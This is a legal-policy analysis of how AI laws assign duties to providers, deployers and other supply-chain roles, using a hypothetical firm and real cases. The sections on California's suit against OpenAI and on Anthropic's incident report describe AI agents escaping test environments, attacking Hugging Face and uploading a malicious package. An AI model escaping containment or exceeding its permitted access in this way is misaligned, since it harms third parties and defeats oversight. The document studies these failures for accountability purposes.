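A single supervisor with enough staff is probably better for problems that arise between the model and the product. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. The amending law specifies only that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources.

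### How the AI Office can investigate

The AI Office can check whether a company's internal arrangements exist in practice. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, allows it to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask staff for explanations. It can also order the company to keep data and give access to its AI systems. For example, an inspector could ask Fennick's engineers when they discovered the two-column problem and the product team when it heard about it.

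Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* sets out the penalties, which include fines for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. A company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 million averages €100,000 a day, so it would pay at most €5,000 a day.

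The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continues, from the day it ends. If Fennick's engineers recorded a fault in 2028 and nobody corrected it until 2031, it could still lead to a fine in 2035.

The Commission has drafted a further regulation on these proceedings, covering matters such as time limits and a company's right to see the evidence against it. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute broadly supports the draft's safeguards on access to the file and its limitation periods. It asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on procedural deadlines.

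Protecting informants matters more when one company holds several roles. An independent supplier or customer might complain about a dangerous product, but a firm that trains, sells and uses its own system has fewer outsiders who know how it works. The best witness to the two-column problem may be an engineer who has left Fennick. If Fennick can identify that engineer from the Commission's file, the next one will be less willing to talk. The final regulation will therefore have to let the Commission remove identifying details while still showing Fennick enough of the evidence to defend itself.

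## Liability when one firm built, supplied and ran the system

The AI Office can fine a company for breaking the AI Act even if nobody has been harmed, because the Act's duties apply before any harm occurs. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they have to claim it under liability law, which determines who must pay for the harm.

Fennick is both provider and deployer of its screening tool, so regulation gives it two sets of duties. Under liability law, someone injured by the tool could recover the loss only once, however many roles Fennick had. Holding every role mainly deprives Fennick of a defence, because it has nobody else to blame.

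### The revised Product Liability Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive to replace its 1985 law. The new directive covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and the old law still governs earlier ones. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

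The directive expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, even for their own use, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. According to the directive's preamble, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive's rule on names is broader than the AI Act's, which covers only high-risk systems, so the dispute over whether a name like "Fennick-Recruit" makes Fennick a provider matters less under the directive.

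If a defective component makes a product defective, the component maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer, as long as the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then settle the shares between themselves. The component maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions.

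A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its change did not affect. This is less strict than the AI Act, under which a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for the whole system. Where product safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, the directive uses that test. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or worsens a hazard.

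Suppose a company uses Fennick's altered weights in an app that answers questions about medicines, and the app tells a user, who ends up in hospital, to take twice the safe dose. The company is the app's manufacturer, but Fennick could be liable as the maker of a defective component if its fine-tuning made the model more likely to give such advice. The small scale of the fine-tuning would not protect Fennick, because the directive has no compute threshold. Fennick could therefore have to pay damages for a fault in weights that the AI Act probably did not require it to test.

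This is uncertain for two reasons. The directive's preamble mentions AI systems but not models, though a model probably counts as software or at least as a component. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Fennick's paid cloud service is clearly commercial, but its free download is harder to classify, and so is the original developer's.

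Firms that keep control of a product stay responsible for longer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts judging a defect must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also can't excuse a defect by saying it arose after the sale if an update under the manufacturer's control caused it. Fennick would find it hard to deny responsibility for a fault in the version of the model that it hosts and updates itself.

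The AI Act can still affect a claim, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. An injured person could use this presumption against a provider that skipped required tests on a high-risk system, but not against a firm that had no duty to test. If the firm had no such duty, a court can order it to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. A firm that trained, sold and ran the system will have most of the relevant documents.

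The directive would do little for the people Fennick's tool is most likely to harm. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify. An older applicant whom the tool unfairly rejects would have to rely on national discrimination law, where the obvious defendant is the employer. The applicant would be suing the company that made the tool only if Fennick was screening its own applicants.

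### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An American case gives some idea how a court might treat a firm with several alleged roles in a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. In October 2024, in a federal court in Florida, she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

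Google had not sold the Character.AI app. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while they worked at Google and that Google had supplied the company with cloud computing. In 2024 Google also licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders. Google argued that it was a separate company and had neither designed nor managed the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She found it plausible that Google was liable as the maker of a component, since it allegedly had a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

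Judge Conway was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did families with similar cases in other states. They did not publish the terms. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether Google supplied a component or knew of the danger.

The ruling is still useful because Judge Conway could consider what Google had allegedly done at each stage, and whether that was enough for each claim, without having to give it a single role. Under the AI Act, a firm that only provides cloud computing, invests, or licenses technology for its own use usually has no role in someone else's chatbot. If Google had also supplied the underlying general-purpose model in the EU, it would have been that model's provider. It would have had to document the model, but would have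 had little responsibility for how the app treated a teenager.

### The Grok images

Google and Character Technologies were separate companies, whereas the Grok case involved a single group. Elon Musk's xAI trained the Grok model and ran the chatbot of the same name. Since March 2025 it had also owned X, the social network where Grok answered users in public.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photos of real people by typing a short request, and many asked it to undress the people shown. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of images. In January 2026, X limited image requests to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing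 clothing.

Several authorities took up different parts of the case.

| Authority | Activity | Law | Where its powers ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, from January 2026 | Running a very large platform with Grok built in | Digital Services Act | The strictest duties applied to X, not to Grok's separate website and app |
| Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, from January 2026 | Letting the images spread on X | Online Safety Act | It could not investigate the making of images in the separate Grok service |
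| Irish and UK data protection authorities, from February 2026 | Using people's personal data to make the images | Data protection law | It protects only identifiable people |
| Paris prosecutors, who searched X's offices in February 2026 | Possible crimes by the company or its managers | French criminal law | They must prove a specific offence |
| The EU's AI Office | Training and supplying the model | AI Act | It could not fine model providers until August 2026, and the Act did not yet ban such systems |

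Ofcom had the clearest problem, because it could examine an image that someone had posted on X but not the making of the same image in the Grok app, even though one group ran both. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography providers and services on which users share content, and a chatbot that makes a picture for one person may be none of these. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the law to such chatbots.

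Ofcom also has trouble acting quickly. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only while a breach continues (Griffiths, 2026). A company could switch off a feature to avoid the order, then switch it on again later. Griffiths suggests allowing orders in advance. He was writing about online services in general, but the weakness would matter for a chatbot whose owner can change its settings overnight. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

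The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its platform every year. According to Vergnolle, X has published three of these assessments, and none mentions Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between the two services, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X's approach would let a corporate group leave out a risk by treating the product that causes it as a separate service. The Commission's investigation could settle the point, but it had not finished by early December 2026.

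The duty appears to have been split within the group. The group had trained the model, could see what users asked for and displayed the results on its own platform, yet the unit that wrote the risk reports left Grok out. The cause may have been the group's priorities more than poor communication. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and she argues that the group removed safeguards or never built them to gain speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, dividing tasks better within the group would not have prevented much.

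### The ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes

The EU responded by adding a ban to the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

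The ban has one test for providers and another for deployers. A provider must not supply a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also must not supply a system that foreseeably and repeatably makes such material without significant technical changes, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider's intentions don't matter in the second case. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, a deployer may use a system with poor safeguards for lawful work, and does not break the ban if the system produces the material by accident. A deployer that deliberately gets around good safeguards breaks the ban.

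If xAI and X offered the January 2026 version of Grok in the EU today, xAI would almost certainly break the ban as the provider, because ordinary users got the images with simple requests. X would probably be a deployer, and it could argue that it ran a general chatbot and never used it for the purpose of making such images. That argument might work for an independent platform, but it would not help a company that was also the provider, because meeting the deployer's test does not excuse failing the provider's.

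Owning the platform should also raise the standard for the provider. Its safeguards must correct misuse that it observes or that others report, and the EU's explanation suggests a provider that keeps control through a platform or website could track such cases. A group that owns a social network can find its chatbot's images on its own site. The developer of a downloadable image generator can see much less, and the explanation allows for this by considering how a provider releases its system.

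Private users are not deployers, so the ban does not apply to them. A teenager who used AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo would have to answer under criminal law instead, while a photo studio that did the same for money would break the ban.

The ban may also not apply to firms in the middle of the chain. It covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not a distributor making it available. If the chatbot Fennick resells could make these images, its maker could be in breach, but Fennick probably would not be. Someone who republishes an image model's weights without an interface supplies a model, not a system, so the ban may not apply to them either.

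These gaps matter because much of the abuse takes place away from large platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including 46 women, depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. For 22 of the members, the sites put a link to a tool for making such images next to the member's name and biography or portrait, which is different from hosting an image. They say that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and propose duties for app stores, payment companies and hosts. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reported that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading.

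The Commission is also consulting until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for the ban, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission could use them to clarify when a company that builds a chatbot into its own platform is a provider as well as a deployer.

The AI Office now supervises Grok on X because the system is part of a very large platform. But the amendment makes the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for such systems, and X has left Grok out of its reports. Officials also need the company's consent to use information from a Digital Services Act case to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. The Commission enforces both laws, so without that consent it could hold evidence of a breach from one case and be unable to use it in the other.

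### California's case against OpenAI

The Grok images came from a product that was already on sale. *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns harm that models allegedly caused while their developer was still testing them.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the model platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and reached five customer datasets.

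The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring, when by the company's own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

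OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the lawsuit by saying it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. The two sides therefore seem to agree that the attack happened, but to disagree about whether OpenAI took enough care and was honest about it. The case is less than three weeks old, and the court does not appear to have ruled on anything yet.

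Bonta relies on California's ban on unfair and misleading business practices and on public nuisance, a rule against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Both can apply to a company that has sold nothing, so he did not need to give OpenAI a role in a supply chain. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The complaint refers to them together as "OpenAI", so it does not have to begin by separating what each one did.

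He is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if every misled customer counted as a violation, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more.

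Blycha and colleagues see a "legal attribution gap" when AI agents cause harm, because technical records can show that someone authorised an agent but not who is legally responsible for it. They are right to worry about this when agents from several companies work together. At OpenAI, one group built the models, ran the agents and set their task, so it is clear whose agents they were. It is harder to determine which duties OpenAI had at that point.

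### Which AI Act role applies before release

Anthropic had similar incidents to OpenAI's. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

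A company testing a new model before release does not fit easily into any AI Act role. It has not placed the model on the market. Running a system itself could count as putting it into service, but only if the company uses the system for its intended purpose, which a test normally does not involve. Even if the company counted as a deployer, it would have no duties under the Act, because the Act exempts work before release.

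The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. For those, the Act has an additional term, "prospective provider", which fits a company that has not released anything. But the rules for prospective providers cover only high-risk systems, and a cybersecurity agent will often not be one. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Anthropic intended its tests to be simulated, so it could argue that they were exempt even though they reached the outside world. On that reading, a company would have fewer duties if its tests reached the outside world by accident than if it had planned for them to.

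The duties for models with systemic risk offer a better route. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. Anthropic and OpenAI already supply such models in Europe, so the Commission could treat the testing of a new model as part of their existing responsibilities. A company that had never released a model would be harder to hold to these duties, even if it ran the same test with the same result. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission is looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Its conclusions may show how far the Commission thinks these duties go.

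The victims of such an incident couldn't claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive either. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service, and companies such as Hugging Face can't claim under the directive at all. The victims would have to sue under ordinary national law, where they would usually need to prove fault.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

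In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission said the directive would help, for example, people who suffered discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment, whom the Product Liability Directive does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

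The testing incidents have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when large AI companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

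Virkkunen's view is easier to defend for prevention than for compensation, since a fine under the AI Act goes to the authorities, not to the company whose systems an agent broke into. But bringing back the 2022 text would not solve the problem by itself. For high-risk systems, its presumption against a provider depended on a breach of the AI Act. For anything else, the claimant would still have needed a duty of care in some other law. A rejected applicant could have used the presumption against Fennick once the high-risk rules applied, but a company attacked by an unreleased model would first have had to find a duty that the developer owed it during testing.

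## Arguments for and against assigning duties by role

A company that is still testing a model may have few duties under the AI Act because it has no role yet. Legislators could fix this by adding a role for testing, but the Act also has no role for a firm that passes on someone else's model, and probably none for Fennick when it publishes its altered weights. With this many gaps, roles may not be a good basis for safety duties.

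The main advantage of assigning duties by role is predictability. Fennick can work out now that it will be the provider of its screening tool under the high-risk rules, so it can plan its tests. A regulator can usually establish the same thing from sales records and product names, without first finding out who knew what.

One can set out the case for roles as four premises:

1. The activities in an AI supply chain are distinct enough for the law to tell them apart.
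2. Whoever holds a role can control the risks that come with it.
3. Firms with different roles can give each other the information they need.
4. If a firm has several roles, adding up the duties of each covers everything it does.

If all four premises are true, every risk has someone who can manage it and has a duty to do so. The AI Act relies on all of them to some extent, and Recital 83 more or less states the last one when it says that firms with several roles should fulfil the duties of each. The premises are plausible when one company makes a product and another uses it, but they are harder to defend for firms like Fennick and for AI agents.

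### Can the law tell the activities apart?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents are hard to fit into the Act's roles, because an agent's risks depend on the tools it can use, the permissions it has and the setting it works in. A customer can change all of these without changing the model. Suppose a recruiter connects Fennick's tool to its email and lets an agent send rejections. The recruiter hasn't trained a model or written any software, but the tool used to rank applicants and now rejects them. It is hard to say whether the recruiter is still only using the system or has begun to build a new one.

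Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that companies whose tools are central to what an agent can do may fall outside the main roles. For example, an agent might check applicants' qualifications through an online database whose owner supplies neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. The Act then relies mainly on a written agreement between that owner and the provider of the high-risk system. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements.

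Sources also define the roles differently. Under the AI Act, a deployer is the organisation that uses a system at work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model for others, and calls the organisation at the end of the chain the "user". A contract that makes "the deployer" responsible for monitoring could therefore mean either Fennick or its customer.

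Supporters of role-based duties can reply that categories can be useful even when their boundaries are unclear. Article 25 already moves the provider's duties to a firm that changes a system's purpose, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* concluded that such rules place accountability with whoever has control. Guidelines could settle the common borderline cases.

An agent's independence is also only a limited obstacle to assigning duties by role, because some organisation decided to use the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system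 and using its output. This is a good answer to a user who blames the system, but it doesn't help divide responsibility among the several companies that may have supplied it.

### Does whoever holds a role control the risk?

The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* applies this to AI supply chains and finds that one party rarely has both. Regulation that focuses on users therefore makes them liable for "risks they cannot understand or control".

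Fennick's customers must monitor a tool whose model they can't inspect. Fennick controls its altered weights, but it probably has no role that would require it to check them, although even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

One reply is that a duty can lead a firm to obtain the control it lacks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource their IT to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect its service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to its data and premises. As a result, suppliers began to offer special terms for financial firms, even though the regulator had not given the suppliers a legal role.

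This worked because banks are valuable customers. A recruitment agency with ten employees is unlikely to get a cloud company to change its contract, and Fennick has no contract at all with the developer whose weights it downloaded. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also predicts that suppliers of agents will resist such terms, because they can't easily tell in advance what an agent will do.

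A better reply is that some risks are best handled by one role. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that a model's developer can prevent it from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content more reliably than many separate companies could by each adding their own safeguards. Giving the developer those duties makes sense while it hosts the model, but much less sense once someone else has downloaded the weights and retrained them.

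### Can the necessary information pass between roles?

Some existing information doesn't reach the firms that need it because companies keep it confidential. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that a contract to share it works only if the buyer can specify what it needs and the supplier understands the request. Fennick might ask the original developer about bias against older workers but not think to ask how the model handles instructions hidden in a document.

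Some information about risks does not exist when the firms sign their contract. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a developer can't fully anticipate risks that appear only after someone has given an agent particular tools in a particular workplace. They argue that firms further down the chain also need the technical means to monitor an agent or override its actions. When agents from different companies interact, managing the risk requires information about the whole group of agents, which no single company can collect.

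The July 2026 amendment partly addresses the first problem by specifying what a high-risk system's original provider must share with a firm that takes over its role. Regulators could also publish a list of questions for users to ask their suppliers. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suppliers would not have to answer, but the list would make it harder for them to refuse. Publishing it would cost little and would probably be most useful to small customers that don't know what to ask.

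Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act to help address risks that nobody has seen yet. The office might then notice that hiring tools from six companies had developed the same fault, but only after the tools had affected some applicants. Pooling could therefore limit the damage but not replace testing by whoever puts the parts together.

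### Do the duties add up?

Recital 83 combines the duties attached to an organization's roles but does not create new ones. None of Fennick's roles requires it to check whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after Fennick alters its weights, and taking on more roles of the same kind would not add that duty.

A second problem is that some duties are written for two separate parties, such as a deployer's duty to inform the provider of a serious incident. When Fennick is both deployer and provider, no outside company will complain if the report never arrives.

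Holding more duties can also give a firm a reason not to look for faults. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of an EU bank that uses AI to score borrowers. The bank has to comply with the AI Act, data protection law, consumer credit law and equality law, among others, and these "ask incompatible questions of the same system". If the bank's monitoring reveals bias, that finding could be evidence of several breaches. A bank that hardly monitors can more plausibly claim that it didn't know about the bias. Fennick has a similar incentive, because one test of its tool could show both that it sold a faulty product and that it treated its own applicants unlawfully.

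Defenders of the AI Act can best reply by citing Fraser and Suzor's condition. A firm with several roles is more likely than most to have knowledge and control at the same time, as Fennick does when it screens its own applicants, so it makes sense to give such a firm all the duties.

The provider's role also covers the whole system, whoever made its parts. This makes the fourth premise fairly convincing for the screening tool, though mostly because one of Fennick's roles already covers nearly everything. The premise is unconvincing for the altered weights, where no role is that broad.

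### Data protection: who in fact decides

EU data protection law also uses roles, but assigns them according to who makes the decisions. A "controller" is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, "alone or jointly with others". Two judgments show how this works when one organisation relies on another's technology. Both interpret a 1995 directive that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced, but the GDPR defines a controller in much the same way.

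The first case concerned Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook used cookies to collect data on the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. According to the German regulator, neither Facebook nor the company told the visitors about this. Wirtschaftsakademie argued that it had no influence over what Facebook did with the data.

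The court disagreed, as its press release *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) explains. Wirtschaftsakademie was jointly responsible with Facebook because it had taken part in deciding why and how Facebook processed the data by setting parameters, such as the audience it wanted statistics about. Using Facebook's platform did not excuse it from responsibility, even though Facebook did not let page owners negotiate its terms.

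A year later, the court limited this principle in *Fashion ID* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019). Fashion ID, an online clothing shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook as soon as they opened the page, even if they didn't click the button or have a Facebook account. The court considered the shop and Facebook jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, because the data would not have been sent without the button. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that.

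The court added that a firm can be jointly responsible without having access to the data, and that joint responsibility need not be equal. Each party's responsibility depends on which stages it took part in and how involved it was.

Dividing responsibility by stage also keeps the duty to inform website visitors workable. The German court that referred the case had worried that a website owner couldn't tell visitors about processing it knew nothing about. Requiring this would in practice ban websites from embedding other companies' content. If the shop is responsible only for collecting and sending the data, it presumably has to explain only those two steps.

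A similar rule for AI safety would divide Fennick's case as follows:

- The original developer would be responsible for the original training.
- Fennick would be responsible for the fine-tuning, including any loss of refusals, because it chose the data and the purpose. The amount of computation would not matter.
- Fennick and a recruiter would be jointly responsible for the ranking if Fennick designed the score and the recruiter chose the criteria.
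- The recruiter alone would be responsible for rejecting people without reading their CVs.

This fits Fennick better than the AI Act does, especially for the altered weights. It could also work for agents, because *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that choosing to use an agent that makes its own decisions is a decision about the means of processing.

The main weakness of assigning duties by role is that a firm may not know its role until a court has examined the facts. The German regulator ordered Wirtschaftsakademie to deactivate its fan page in November 2011, and the Court of Justice did not decide who was responsible until June 2018. A delay of more than six years is bad for a privacy notice and worse for safety testing, which somebody has to do before the product reaches users.

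### Contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have done to prevent the harm. The regulated user would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider the companies that built and adapted the system.

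Microsoft funded the research, but that doesn't seem a strong reason to distrust the proposal, which would extend regulation to suppliers like Microsoft. The proposal would still leave the main responsibility with their customers, though.

The table applies the four factors to an example in which a recruiter uses Fennick's tool and unfairly rejects older applicants. In this example, Fennick's fine-tuning data included few people over fifty.

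| Factor | Original developer | Fennick | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Possibly, through its training data | Fine-tuned the model on unrepresentative data | Set the cut-off score |
| Knowledge | Does not know the tool exists | Knows the data and can compare customers | Sees the individual applicants |
| Control | None over Fennick's copy | Can retrain the model or withdraw the tool | Can change the cut-off or ignore the scores |
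| Ability to prevent the harm | Could have tested the original model for age bias | Could have tested the tool on different age groups | Could have read a sample of rejected CVs |

On these facts, Fennick should probably have most of the responsibility. But the recruiter is the user, so it would presumably remain primarily responsible under the proposal. The paper doesn't explain how much the four factors could reduce the user's share. This problem doesn't arise when Fennick screens its own applicants, because it is then both the user and the company that adapted the model.

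The paper discusses two ways to bring suppliers under regulation. Regulators could make users obtain contractual promises from suppliers, as the Financial Conduct Authority does for outsourcing, or they could regulate important suppliers directly. The British Treasury can already designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then submit yearly self-assessments and take part in tests and incident exercises. Designation would suit a few large model companies that serve many banks, but it would do little about Fennick, whose failure would hardly threaten an industry.

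The main weakness of the four factors is that they are easier to apply after an accident than before a release. Fennick's engineers can't use them to work out in advance which tests they must run and which they can leave to someone else. The factors also need weights, because without them a party with little knowledge but a lot of control, such as a cloud company hosting a model it has never tested, could be judged either mainly or hardly responsible.

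Considering what a firm knows when assigning duties could also reward firms that avoid looking for faults, like the bank that hardly monitors. A legislator could reduce this problem by also considering what the firm should have known. But the legislator would then have to specify what each kind of firm should find out, which is much like assigning duties by role.

### Rules for whole firms

Another approach is to regulate the developer as an organisation, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act do. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that these laws base their stricter duties on the developer's characteristics rather than on a particular system and its intended use.

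SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of their models. A company like OpenAI therefore has duties while it is still testing a model, and a regulator doesn't first have to decide whether testing makes it a provider or a deployer. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a company can't escape these duties just by splitting into smaller companies.

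SB 53 would not apply to Fennick, because training the model it downloaded took only 3 percent of the law's compute threshold and Fennick's fine-tuning adds almost nothing. Fennick could publish the weights of a model that readily writes malicious code and have no duty under this law.

Gardhouse and colleagues identify the approach's main weakness as the risk that a law for large developers may miss dangerous agents that smaller companies develop or use. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but a company with fifty employees can't easily do the same work as OpenAI. A rule for whole firms also lets each firm decide which department does what, so it would not by itself make Fennick's engineers tell the product team about a fault.

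It is still a good approach to catastrophic risks from the largest developers, because few firms could cause them and the harm could occur before any sale. It is less suited to preventing unfair hiring, because even a small company using an ordinary model can hire unfairly.

### Two roles in Colorado

Colorado's new law on automated decisions has only two roles, developer and deployer. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing and lending. The state's first AI act, passed in 2024, never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026.

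The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the January date on 20 November. He also points out that the law applies to organisations of any size, including small firms and non-profits.

The state's attorney general published draft rules in October and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise isn't binding. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date firms must comply.

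*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires a developer to give deployers instructions and a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and, as far as the developer knows, the kinds of data used in training. The developer must also tell deployers about important updates. A deployer must tell people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's part in it within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review as far as is commercially reasonable.

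The table compares Fennick's roles under the two laws, assuming that it does business in Colorado.

| Activity | Role under the AI Act | Role in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the screening tool | Provider | Developer |
| Offers its altered weights | Probably none | Developer, if it designed or markets them for use in hiring tools |
| Resells an ordinary chatbot | Distributor | None, if nobody markets it for important decisions and its terms forbid such use |
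| Uses the tool it sells on its own applicants | Provider and deployer | Developer and deployer |
| Builds a different screening tool only for its own use | Provider and deployer | Deployer |

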